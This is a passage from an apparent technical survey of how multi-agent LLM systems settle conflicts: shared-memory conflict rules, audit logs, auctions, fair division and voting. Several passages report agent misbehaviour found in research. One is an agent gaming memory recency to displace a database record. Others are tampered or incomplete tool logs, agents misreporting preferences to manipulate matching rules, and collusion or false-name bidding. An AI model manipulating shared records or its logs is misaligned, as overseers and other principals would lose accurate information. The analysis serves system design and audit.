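A fixed ranking doesn't account for how much each outcome affects the agents. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, tested whether language models could do better when robots compete for the same destination. In their example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. A rule that favours the lower-numbered robot gives G to robot 1, so robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach H. If robot 2 gets G and robot 1 goes to H, both arrive within 5 steps.

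The researchers ran each of seven models five times on each of 100 maps, which had two to six robots and as many goals. Each robot ranked the goals, and the robots exchanged rankings once. When two or more robots wanted the same goal or cell, each robot's copy of the model named the robot that should get it, without seeing the other copies' answers. If the answers differed, the robots waited a step and the models answered once more. If the answers differed again, the winner was chosen at random. The researchers repeated every run from the same rankings, using the lowest-index rule to settle conflicts.

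The models faced 8,511 conflicts in total. The table gives the average number of steps until the last robot arrived. The best possible assignment would give an average of 13.17.

| Model | Steps with lowest-index rule | Steps with model deciding | Agreement at first attempt | Conflicts settled by random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.37 | 13.74 | 96.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14.06 | 13.78 | 99.0% | 0.0% |
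| Phi-4 14B | 15.26 | 14.26 | 90.2% | 0.6% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 16.21 | 14.77 | 90.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 18.13 | 15.37 | 95.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.16 | 17.07 | 70.7% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.26 | 17.36 | 60.6% | 16.3% |

Every model had a lower average than the rule. The averages exclude runs that failed to finish within 100 steps, which happened 9 times when the models decided and 37 times when the rule did. But the gain did not hold in every run, and Llama 3.2 3B reached the best possible result in 135 runs, compared with 145 for the rule.

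The comparison does not show that the task requires a language model. The prompts already contained the distances and the payoffs of the possible agreements. A short program could use those numbers to pick the winner that minimises the longest trip, and copies of it would always agree. The study's rule ignores distance, so some or all of the models' advantage may come from having better information.

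The conditions were also unusually favourable to agreement. All the robots in a run used the same model, knew this, and shared the goal of finishing early. The retailer's agent and the translation firm's agent may run on different models, and each would have a reason to name itself.

### Rules for contested facts

A ticket can settle who gets a grid cell but not when a file arrived, so rules for contested facts depend on the claims themselves. Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, identifies four such rules in current systems, using the example of a memory that lists a patient's medication as penicillin until another agent writes amoxicillin. The system can keep the newest entry, keep the one with the higher confidence, wait for a clinician to confirm, or follow a written policy for that kind of fact. Storing both entries leaves the choice to later agents, which, as *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent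 LLM Systems* (2026) points out, have no principled way to make it.

The Conflict Resolution Tracer, which Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026) present in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, combines several of these considerations in one score. It sits between the agents and their shared memory and uses no language model. Each new claim goes through four stages:

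1. The software checks where the claim came from and grades its evidence. It ignores the agent's own statement of how confident it is.
2. It freezes an entry if agents keep changing the value back and forth, so that repetition alone cannot establish a claim. Otherwise it locks the entry.
3. If the new claim contradicts the stored one, it scores both.
4. It saves the winner and archives the loser, with a record of where each came from.

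The score is S = w₁R + w₂C + w₃T, where the weights add up to 1 and are one third each by default. R, for recency, starts at 1 and halves over a period that the operator can change from the default of 24 hours. C is the grade for verified evidence, multiplied by its relevance. A database record gets 0.90, a document 0.75 and an agent's unsupported claim 0.30. T is the share of the agent's past claims in the same subject area that proved correct, and it starts at 0.5 for a new agent.

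If the two scores differ by less than 0.05, the system abstains, keeping the stored claim active and the new one pending. An abstention can be used to flag the conflict for human review.

Jlassi and colleagues used three datasets to compare this with always keeping the newest entry. In a wrong overwrite, the correct value was among the claims but the system chose another.

| Data | Method | Cases decided | Correct when decided | Wrong overwrites, as a share of decisions |
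|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours on social media | Tracer | 73.74% | 17.66% | Not measurable |
| | Newest entry | 100% | 16.00% | Not measurable |
| Questions answered from web sources | Tracer | 20.61% | 42.16% | 3.9% |
| | Newest entry | 89.49% | 38.37% | 12.2% |
| Synthetic agent memory | Tracer | 57.73% | 69.17% | 12.7% |
| | Newest entry | 96.56% | 58.83% | 23.3% |

The Tracer made fewer wrong overwrites but left many more cases undecided. Its gain in accuracy was statistically significant only on the synthetic data, where the percentages imply that it made about 583 fewer correct decisions and about 759 fewer wrong ones. That trade-off suits a medical record but not a system that has to answer every query.

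The web questions are a weak test of the scoring formula because the researchers gave every claim the same recency and trust, so the claims differed only in evidence. A version that used recency alone could not separate them, but it still decided 85 of the 495 questions, presumably because the sources agreed. The full formula decided 102. By subtraction, the score settled only about 17 contested questions and got about 7 of them right. Most of the reduction in wrong overwrites came from declining to decide.

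### What the weights decide

The default weights can let an unsupported claim displace a well-supported one. Suppose a database record gives a supplier's daily deadline as noon, and an agent writes, with no evidence, that it is 1 p.m. Both sources have a trust score of 0.5, and both claims have a relevance of 1. The scores below were calculated from the published formula as an illustration, and Jlassi and colleagues do not report them.

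| Claim | Recency | Evidence | Trust | Score | Outcome against the new claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New claim without evidence | 1.000 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.600 | |
| Database record, 12 hours old | 0.707 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.702 | Record wins |
| Database record, 1 day old | 0.500 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.633 | System abstains |
| Database record, 3 days old | 0.125 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.508 | New claim wins |

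The record is safe for about 21 hours. After two days the unsupported claim wins, even though nothing has cast doubt on the record. An agent that wanted to change the deadline could do so by waiting, without forging any evidence.

The weights therefore determine how much evidence a day of freshness can offset. A 24-hour half-life may be sensible for the number of items in a warehouse. A contractual deadline is no less accurate a day later, so it needs a much longer half-life or a smaller weight on recency. With weights of 0.2 for recency, 0.5 for evidence and 0.3 for trust, the database record in this example would win at any age, so even a correct update from an agent without documents could never replace it.

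A system can also compare the criteria in order instead of adding them up. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that tracks the state of software projects. The system compares the strength of evidence first, uses recency only to break a tie, and consults a language model only if both are equal. A newer claim therefore cannot override one with stronger evidence. The system keeps the losing claim and marks it as contested.

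On the synthetic data, however, a version of the Tracer that scored only evidence made wrong overwrites in 24.2% of its decisions, nearly twice the rate of the full formula. An operator would so have to test the weights on past disputes of the same kind. No choice of weights helps with the translation order if each company's delivery log counts as a database record of the same age from an equally trusted source. The scores are then identical, and the system abstains.

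### Replay as a form of audit

One advantage of a fixed rule is that an auditor can rerun it on the same inputs and should get the same result. When Jlassi and colleagues submitted claims one at a time, every replay ended in exactly the same state. When they submitted the same claims concurrently, the results matched in 30% of runs on one workload and in none on two others. The system lost no claims, but the set of active claims varied. One likely reason is that a near-tie leaves the earlier claim active, so the result can still depend on the order of arrival.

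Replay is harder when a language model makes some of the decisions, since it may answer differently the second time. Wang proves that, within a standard model of database transactions, replays can be consistent only if the system logs and reuses each of the language model's decisions. None of the deployed systems Wang audited did this.

Chen and colleagues tested a log that records every change of state. Each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents and the previous entry, so altering an entry creates a mismatch. A separate program rebuilt all 156 saved checkpoints from the log and rejected all 1,332 damaged versions that the researchers made by deleting, duplicating, swapping or changing entries. It could reject them all only because the researchers had kept a copy of the final entry elsewhere. Without that copy, the program accepted logs with the end cut off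 and altered logs with recalculated hashes.

Even an unaltered log may be false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (*Hearsay*, 2026) added a hash chain to a coding tool's log and made the tool leave out or invent text as it ran. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. In 19 of 28 runs with another tool, without any interference, the log lacked actions that the model had requested and the tool had refused.

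Comparing the log with a second, independently written one detects many more alterations. Dai and colleagues recorded the traffic between the tool, the model and the computer from outside the tool, then compared the two logs. They identified 64 of 66 altered logs and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. They also examined sixteen widely used agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. If the translation firm's agent runs on one of these, replaying its log would show the retailer only that the log is internally consistent.

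## Allocating contested resources by auction and fair division

An auction, unlike a fixed rule, uses agents' reports of how much they value a resource to decide who gets it and who pays. But if a report costs nothing, an agent whose principal would gain $25 from an hour on a computing cluster may as well claim $1,000.

In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports into an outcome, and sometimes into payments. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The best-known strategy-proof mechanism for allocating resources is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists who published its parts between 1961 and 1973.

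### How the VCG mechanism works

Each agent reports what every possible outcome is worth to it. The mechanism picks x*, the outcome with the highest total reported value, and charges each agent for the value that its presence costs everyone else. If vⱼ(x) is the value that agent j reports for outcome x, agent i pays

pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*)

Both sums leave out agent i. The first is the most the others could get if agent i were absent, and the second is what they get when agent i takes part.

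Suppose a cluster has two identical computing blocks, and agents A, B and C each want one. They value a block at $10, $7 and $4.

| Agent | Others' value without it | Others' value with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wins) | $11 | $7 | $4 |
| B (wins) | $14 | $10 | $4 |
| C (loses) | $17 | $17 | $0 |

If C bids $8, it wins a block in B's place but pays $7 for something worth $4 to it, losing $3. If B bids $3 to save money, it loses the block and the $3 profit it would have made. A would still pay $4 if it bid $1,000.

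The same logic holds in general. Agent i's gain is its true value for the chosen outcome minus its payment. By the payment formula, this equals its true value plus the others' reported values for that outcome, minus an amount that agent i cannot influence. When agent i reports truthfully, the mechanism chooses the outcome that maximises the sum of the first two terms, so a false report cannot increase agent i's gain, even if the other agents are lying.

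The argument assumes that each agent knows its own value, can afford to pay it, and cares only about value minus payment. The money must also go to someone other than the bidders. If A, B and C shared the revenue equally, C could bid $6.90, still lose, and raise its share from $2.67 to $4.60.

### Collusion and owners with several agents

VCG deters an agent from misreporting alone, but it doesn't deter several agents from misreporting together. Suppose A needs both blocks and values the pair at $12, while B and C each want one block and value it at $3. If all three report their values truthfully, A gets both blocks and pays $6.

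Now suppose B and C each bid $12. Their bids total $24, so they beat A and get one block each. Neither pays anything. B's payment is the highest total the others could reach without B, which is $12, minus C's winning bid of $12. The same calculation gives zero for C. The blocks now produce $6 of real value instead of $12.

B could not profit by doing this alone. If it bid $12 while C bid $3, both would win, but B would pay $9 for a block worth $3. The scheme therefore requires B and C to coordinate, which is easy when they have the same owner. A principal that wants two blocks at $3 each could register two agents, have each bid $12, and get both blocks free, whereas it would have to pay $12 to win the pair through a single agent.

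Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved in 2004 that no auction for bundles can both prevent bidders from gaining by using false names and always choose the most valuable outcome. VCG withstands false names in some settings, including the first example, where nobody needs a pair. But bidders there can still collude by bidding low or not bidding. For example, if A and B gave C a dollar to stay away, the price would fall from $4 to zero.

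Running several agents can also cost an honest principal money. Suppose A and C, with values of $10 and $4, belong to one company and B belongs to another. A wins, and it pays $4 only because the company's other agent, C, bid that amount. If the company bid as one participant, it would pay nothing, because its use of one block would not deprive B of anything.

The VCG mechanism analysed by Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, avoids this problem by treating all of a participant's tasks as one bid and computing the payment by removing the whole participant, not one task. They state that its guarantee does not extend to coalitions. The approach also works only if the market can identify which agents belong to the same participant. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a paper on reputation in agent markets, lists ways that platforms do this,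 such as verified payment methods and business credentials. An open market where anyone can create an agent for almost nothing may have neither.

Agents may collude without an agreement. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, describes collusion that emerges from how bidding programs learn, with no communication between them. Banning messages between bidders would therefore not be enough to prevent it. The standard definitions of resistance to coalitions do not cover this case.

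### Why two agents cannot always complete a good trade

In the examples so far, only the bidders have private values. Allocation is harder when the agent holding the resource also has one. Suppose one principal owns the cluster hour, which is worth $25 to it, and another would pay up to $40. Any price between those figures leaves both better off. But if neither agent knows the other's figure, the seller's agent may insist on $38 while the buyer's agent refuses to go above $27, and the trade fails.

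Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no protocol can completely remove this problem. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible item. Each side knows its own value and sees the other's as a random draw, independent of its own, from a continuous range. The two ranges overlap, so that a trade may or may not be worthwhile. Under these conditions, no mechanism can have all four of the following properties:

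- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each agent does best by reporting truthfully if the other does too.
- Neither agent expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the trade has to add money.

VCG has the first three. In the example, the buyer would pay $25 and the seller would receive $40, so a third party would have to contribute $15, which is the entire gain from the trade.

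The theorem covers open-ended bargaining as well as formal auctions, because any bargaining equilibrium has an equivalent mechanism in which both sides report truthfully. It would also apply to more capable agents, since the proof already assumes that both sides reason perfectly.

The loss can be moderate. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the best protocol without a subsidy completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. This captures 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. It misses the trade in the example, where the difference is $15.

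The theorem does not apply if the ranges do not overlap. If everyone knows that the hour is worth at most $30 to the seller and at least $35 to the buyer, a fixed price of $32 always works. The loss also tends to shrink as more buyers and sellers join the market.

### When constraints cross

The VCG mechanism has to find the most valuable outcome exactly, and how hard this is depends on how the resource limits interact. Lovén and colleagues study markets in which agents buy computing services that rely on shared equipment. Each piece of equipment limits the combined use of all the services that depend on it.

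The limits are nested or disjoint if, for any two of them, either they cover separate sets of services or one covers everything the other does. For example, a building's power limit covers all its servers, and each rack's limit covers only the servers in that rack. When the limits have this structure and each request is for one unit, a greedy method finds the best outcome by going through the requests from most to least valuable and accepting each one that still fits. A program can do this quickly and compute exact VCG payments from the result.

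Limits cross when they overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose job 1 needs server A, job 3 needs server B, and job 2 needs both. If xᵢ is 1 when job i runs and 0 when it does not, the limits are

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1

Suppose job 2 conflicts with jobs 1 and 3, which can run together, and the three jobs are worth $3, $4 and $3 in order. The greedy method accepts job 2 first, which blocks the other two, for a total of $4. Running jobs 1 and 3 instead would be worth $6.

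The greedy method also gives agents a reason to lie if the market combines it with the VCG payment formula. The agent for job 2 would win but pay $6, a loss of $2, so it would do better to bid nothing. The agent for job 1 would not win if it bid its true value of $3, but if it bid $5, the greedy method would accept jobs 1 and 3, and the agent would pay only $1.

The crossing does not harm VCG itself. With the exact best outcome, jobs 1 and 3 run at a price of $1 each, and no agent can gain by misreporting. A program can find that outcome here by checking all eight combinations of jobs, but the number of combinations doubles with each added job. The general problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case.

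Prices can also sometimes resolve conflicts when limits cross. If each server costs $2.50, jobs 1 and 3 will each buy one and job 2 will not pay $5 for both. Lovén and colleagues identify a wider class of limits, including some that cross, for which such prices always exist. Outside that class, no such prices existed in about 8% of rounds on the networks they generated.

### The simulation results

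Lovén and colleagues ran 32,020 simulations. Their main comparison used three networks with the same eight pieces of equipment and the same capacities. In the first, the equipment formed a tree, so the limits were nested. The second added one link to that tree, which made two limits cross. In the third, every piece of shared equipment served every service.

On the network with one crossing, the greedy method missed the best outcome in 14.7% of rounds at high load, 1.3% at medium load and none at low load. It never missed on the other two networks, as the theory requires. In the worst of the 2,000 high-load rounds, the greedy outcome still had 95.3% of the best possible value.

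Even these small losses were enough to make lying profitable. In 620 runs covering 20 combinations of capacity and number of agents, the researchers searched for false reports that would benefit a single agent. With VCG payments, they found none on the two networks without a crossing. On the third, an agent could gain by lying at 13 of the 20 combinations, the same 13 where the greedy method sometimes missed the best outcome.

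In the same study's simulations, an ordinary market did worse on this test. The market raised and lowered prices in response to demand, stopped after 15 adjustments, and then gave priority to the agents that reported the largest gains. On the tree, where agents could not profit from misreporting under VCG, an agent could do so in this market in 4% of runs at full capacity and 94% at a tenth of full capacity. The most profitable misreport was usually to overstate values by 10% to 30%.

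The 14.7% figure does not indicate how often real systems lose value, because the researchers chose the networks and the load. When they combined the recorded steps of two language-model agents into a workload with a crossing, the greedy method missed the best outcome in 2.6% of rounds. A policy can also create a crossing where the equipment has none. On the tree, a shared budget for two services in different parts of the network made the greedy method miss the best outcome in 14.4% of rounds.

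One remedy is an intermediary that hides the crossing by offering less than the equipment can deliver. It could sell servers A and B only separately, which would exclude job 2, or only as a pair, which would allow one job at a time. In the simulation, this kind of restriction reduced missed rounds from 14.7% to zero, but the market accepted about 18 fewer units of work per round, out of about 92.

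Allocating resources by price can be about as fast as central planning. *Autonomic Federated-Market Orchestration for the Edge-Cloud Continuum* (Lovén, Morabito and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,005 trials on four virtual machines, each with a broker that exchanged prices with the others. Average delays were within 1.5% of those under a central planner that had the same number of processes and could see every machine. The trials did not test whether anyone could gain by misreporting.

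### Auctions that repeat

The VCG guarantee applies to one round at a time. Suppose an agent has a budget of $8 and values an hour of computing at $9 both today and tomorrow. The price set by the other bids is $8 today and $2 tomorrow. If the agent bids truthfully today, it wins and gains $1 but has no money left for tomorrow. If it sits out today, it gains $7 tomorrow.

*Inference Auctions* (2026) addresses this problem in a market for running AI models. It proposes a bidding program that converts a user's values and remaining budget into bids for each batch of requests, without forecasting future demand. The program is designed to bid below the user's true value when money is short, so its bids are no longer a reliable measure of that value.

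Agents may also avoid bidding truthfully because a truthful bid reveals information. A buyer that bids $40 every day shows the seller that it would pay $40, and the seller can respond with a minimum price of $39. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) uses a chain of auctions to assign the steps of a task. It gets truthful bidding only by assuming that agents are myopic, meaning that each cares only about the current transaction. That assumption does not fit an agent with a long-running goal well. Economists have extended the VCG idea to values that change over time. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* calls this extension the dynamic pivot mechanism, but it does not by itself solve the budget problem.

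### When the operator cheats

In a strategy-proof auction, an agent doesn't need to outguess other agents, but it must still trust the operator that collects the bids. In the first example, A and B pay $4 each because C bids $4. An operator that keeps the revenue could invent another bidder at $6.99. A and B would still win, but each would pay that amount instead. If the bids are sealed, neither can check what the others bid.

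Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026) show in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* that the operator can overcharge an agent without inventing a bidder, by misreporting a real bid. In their example, two agents share a server that can give each of them up to 2 units, but only 3 in total. They bid $10 and $5 per unit. The first agent gets 2 units and pays $5, which is what the second loses by getting 1 unit instead of 2. If the operator pretends that the second agent bid $6, the first agent pays $6. The first agent cannot tell this from an honest auction in which the second agent did bid $6.

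The paper calls a mechanism credible if the operator cannot profit by deviating from its rules in a way that no individual bidder could detect. It extends a 2020 result for single items by Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li. When agents compete for shared capacity, and under some conditions on how much they are likely to value it, no single-round sealed-bid mechanism can maximise the operator's revenue, be strategy-proof and be credible. An operator can have two of these properties. For example, a fixed price per unit is strategy-proof and credible but usually earns less.

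In simulations, altering an existing bid earned the operator at most 0.02% of the total value the market created, while inventing a bidder earned it between 0.9% and 2.2%. Neither changed who won, so the cheating took money from the agents without reducing the total value.

One solution is to make the auction public. Agents broadcast their own bids under verified identities from a list fixed in advance, and anyone can recompute the result. In the simulations, these checks caught every altered record. When the researchers removed the check against the list, an invented bidder went undetected in all 1,200 rounds. The list does not help if the operator has secretly registered one of the agents on it.

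The other solution is to remove the operator's motive to cheat. The operator earns a flat fee for each unit delivered, and the agents' payments go directly to the owners of the resources. This works only if the operator has no stake in those payments. Many marketplaces charge a commission based on price, which makes cheating profitable again.

Suppliers can also cheat by hiding capacity. If only A and B want the two blocks, VCG charges them nothing because neither displaces anyone. If the supplier hides one block, A wins the other and pays $7. The supplier earns more, but the total value falls from $17 to $10. Neither a public auction nor a flat fee for the operator prevents this. Lovén and colleagues give a payment rule that prevents it if the supplier's costs are known. If the costs are private, the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem implies that no rule can be fully efficient and truthful without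 a subsidy or forced participation.

### Do language models bid truthfully?

A strategy-proof mechanism makes truthful bidding the best choice, but an agent still has to recognise this. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older models in auctions with three bidders, each with a private value from $0 to $49. In the sealed-bid version, the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. In the ascending-clock version, the price rose in steps, and each agent chose whether to stay in or leave. Both versions reward truthfulness equally.

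| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bid | Average bid minus value, ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

All four bid too low in the sealed auction. The most common explanation in their written plans was that a bid just below the value would preserve a profit. In this auction, bidding below the value only lowers the chance of winning, although it is sensible when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o's plans included bids below its value about as often under a first-price, second-price or third-price rule, so it seems to have used the same approach for all three.

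A principal can lose the resource because its agent underbids. In the second-price auctions, GPT-4o's bids averaged 88% of value. At that rate, it would bid $35.20 for an hour worth $40 and lose to a rival that bids its true value of $36.

When the researchers added a short explanation to the instructions that the bid determines whether the agent wins but not what it pays, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the models to think about their opponents raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. The models rarely repeated the explanation in their plans even when it improved their bids, so an agent's description of its strategy is a poor guide to how well it will bid.

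Newer models made almost no errors under the standard description, with an average error of $0.03 across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Describing the same rule's payment as a "price to win" determined by the other bids raised Claude Sonnet 5's average error to $8.70, because in many of its plans it mistook the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the best strategy for that type. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. A platform should therefore test its wording on the models that will bid, and repeat the test when those models change.

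*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with published experiments on people. People tend to overbid in second-price auctions, while three of the models underbid and GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly its value. A designer therefore cannot assume that agents will repeat human mistakes. The models did follow some human patterns. In an online auction with a fixed closing time, they placed 63% of the decisive bids in the last period, compared with 7% when late bids extended the auction. A fixed deadline can therefore give faster agents an advantage that an auction should remove.

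Inaccurate bids do not always change who wins an auction. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports 30 VCG auctions for each of two small models. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The resource still went to the agent that valued it most in all 60 auctions. Errors of that size change the winner only when the competing values are close.

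A market can also use a first-price auction, which doesn't encourage truthful bidding. The winner pays its own bid, so everyone has a reason to bid low. If an agent with a value of $10 bids $6.50, a rival with a value of $7 can win at $6.80, and $3 of value is lost. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) study first-price auctions that decide which AI agent answers a user's prompt. They argue that competition among agents limits this loss, and their simulations with strategic bidders support the argument. First-price auctions are also easier to trust, because a winner knows what it should pay without seeing the other bids. In the simulations of cheating operators, the operator gained nothing under this rule by altering bids or inventing bidders.

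### Dividing resources without money

Agents inside one organisation often have no money of their own, but fair-division rules can allocate resources among them without payments. One of the most widely used rules for computing resources is dominant resource fairness. Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed it in 2011, and the cluster software Hadoop offers it as a scheduling option.

Dominant resource fairness allocates resources among agents that need several of them in fixed proportions. An agent's dominant resource is the one it uses most as a fraction of total supply, and that fraction is its dominant share. The rule repeatedly allocates resources for one more task to the agent with the smallest dominant share, until no more tasks fit.

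Suppose a cluster has 9 CPUs and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of agent A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 gigabytes, and each of agent B's needs 3 CPUs and 1 gigabyte. A task for A takes 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. A task for B takes 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is CPUs.

| Step | Next task | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | CPUs used | Memory used |
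|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 GB |
| 2 | A | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 5 GB |
| 3 | A | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 9 GB |
| 4 | B | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8 | 10 GB |
| 5 | A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 9 | 14 GB |

A runs three tasks and B runs two, and each has two-thirds of its dominant resource. If the owner had instead given each of them half the cluster, or 4.5 CPUs and 9 gigabytes, A could have run only two whole tasks and B only one.

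Ghodsi and colleagues proved that the rule has four properties when agents can run fractions of a task. No agent does worse than it would with an equal share of the cluster. No agent would prefer another's allocation to its own. No agent can run more tasks without another running fewer. And no agent can gain by misstating what its tasks need. For example, if A claimed 2 CPUs per task instead of 1, it would complete only 2.25 tasks instead of 3, because the rule would give it CPUs it could not use.

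The rule doesn't account for how valuable the tasks are. If each of A's tasks is worth $1 and each of B's is worth $10, the allocation above produces $23, while three tasks for B and none for A would produce $30. An owner can give some agents more weight, but must then decide how much each agent's work matters.

An agent can also defeat the rule by registering under false names. If A registers as two agents, each name receives its own share. With whole tasks, A's two names run four tasks in total and B runs only one. Within one organisation, the owner can prevent this by assigning shares to departments or projects instead of individual agents. Among strangers, the rule needs the same identity checks as an auction.

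It also assumes that more of each resource is better and that the agents can split the supply, so it cannot settle a dispute over goals, such as whether the power grid's battery should charge or discharge.

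## Combining objectives by voting, weighted sums and bargaining

Agents that pursue different goals need a way to combine them into one decision. They can rank the possible outcomes and vote. A program can add up how much each outcome is worth to each agent. Or the agents can bargain, each knowing what it would have if the talks failed.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose three agents have to agree on what a delivery network should put first.

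| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Speed | Cost | Safety |
| B | Cost | Safety | Speed |
| C | Safety | Speed | Cost |

A and C prefer speed to cost, A and B prefer cost to safety, and B and C prefer safety to speed. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

Voting on two options at a time hides the cycle, but the order of the votes then decides the result. If the first vote is between speed and cost, speed wins and then loses to safety. If the first vote is between cost and safety, cost wins and then loses to speed. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the outcome.

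If three agents each ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 5.6%) would produce a cycle. The share rises with more agents and more options. But preferences are rarely random, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer.

### Arrow's theorem

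Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose two or more agents each rank the same three or more outcomes, with ties allowed, and a protocol turns their rankings into a collective one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, no protocol can satisfy all five of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** The protocol accepts every possible combination of rankings.
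- **Social ordering:** The result is always a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** If every agent strictly prefers one outcome to another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** If no agent changes how it ranks x against y, the collective ranking of x against y does not change either.
- **Non-dictatorship:** There is no agent whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want.

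A protocol in which agents rank outcomes must therefore violate at least one condition, and its designer should know which. Majority voting on pairs violates the second condition. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, violates independence. Suppose four plans earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to last place. One agent ranks them P, Q, R, S, and two agents rank them Q, P, R, S. Q wins by 11 points to 10. If the first agent moves Q to the bottom of its list, Q falls to 9 points and P wins, although no agent has changed the order in which it ranks P and Q.

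A fixed priority among the agents violates non-dictatorship. Within one organisation, the owner may want this, for example if a safety program should always prevail over a cost program. But neither the retailer nor the translation firm would accept the lower rank.

An owner may also be able to drop the first condition. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem does not limit how a person weighs moral values, because a value, unlike a voter's preferences, allows only one ranking of a given set of options. The same reasoning applies to a program with a fixed goal. If the utility knows how its programs will rank the possible battery schedules, it only needs a rule that works for those rankings. The operator of a marketplace open to strangers' agents cannot know the rankings in advance.

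### Why agents can gain from a false ranking

Many protocols need only a winner, not a full ranking, but this does not remove the difficulty. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no voting rule can have all of the following properties:

- It accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- It always selects exactly one winner.
- At least three different outcomes can win.
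- No agent always gets the outcome it likes best among those that can win.
- It is strategy-proof.

Suppose the agents choosing among speed, cost and safety vote first between speed and cost, then between the winner and safety. If every agent votes honestly, safety wins, which is A's last choice. If A votes for cost in the first round, even though speed is its first choice, cost beats speed and then safety, so A gets its second choice.

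False rankings can also hurt everyone. In the Borda example, the first agent wins by placing Q last. If the other two respond by placing P last, Q and R tie with 9 points each. All three agents think R is worse than both P and Q, yet R has an even chance of winning if the protocol breaks ties by lot.

Limited knowledge and computational difficulty do little to prevent vote manipulation when a few agents choose among a few plans. Some argue that voters rarely know enough to manipulate a vote. For some voting rules, finding a useful false ballot is also NP-hard, so the computation can become impractical as the number of candidates grows. But four plans have only 24 possible rankings, and a program that knows the other ballots can try them all.

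*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) uses such a search as the answer key for a benchmark of 600 small elections under five voting rules. The benchmark shows the model everyone else's ballots before it votes. The paper reports baselines but no scores for language models. It cites an earlier experiment with more than 100,000 neural networks, in which the Borda count was comparatively easy to manipulate and instant-runoff voting was comparatively hard. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices until one remains.

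Some evidence suggests that language-model agents manipulate when they can. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that ranked possible partners and knew all the other agents' preferences. Under the Boston mechanism, a simple rule that favours first choices, agents that misreported their preferences got partners they liked better. Under EADA, a more complicated rule, misreporting often left them worse off. A complicated rule may discourage some manipulation, but an agent that tries to manipulate it can harm its own principal.

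Payments can restore the incentive to report preferences truthfully, as in the VCG mechanism. Without payments, a designer has to restrict the choice, use randomness or collect more information than rankings.

### Preferences along a line

Both theorems require at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, a majority vote is strategy-proof, though someone must first choose which two to vote on.

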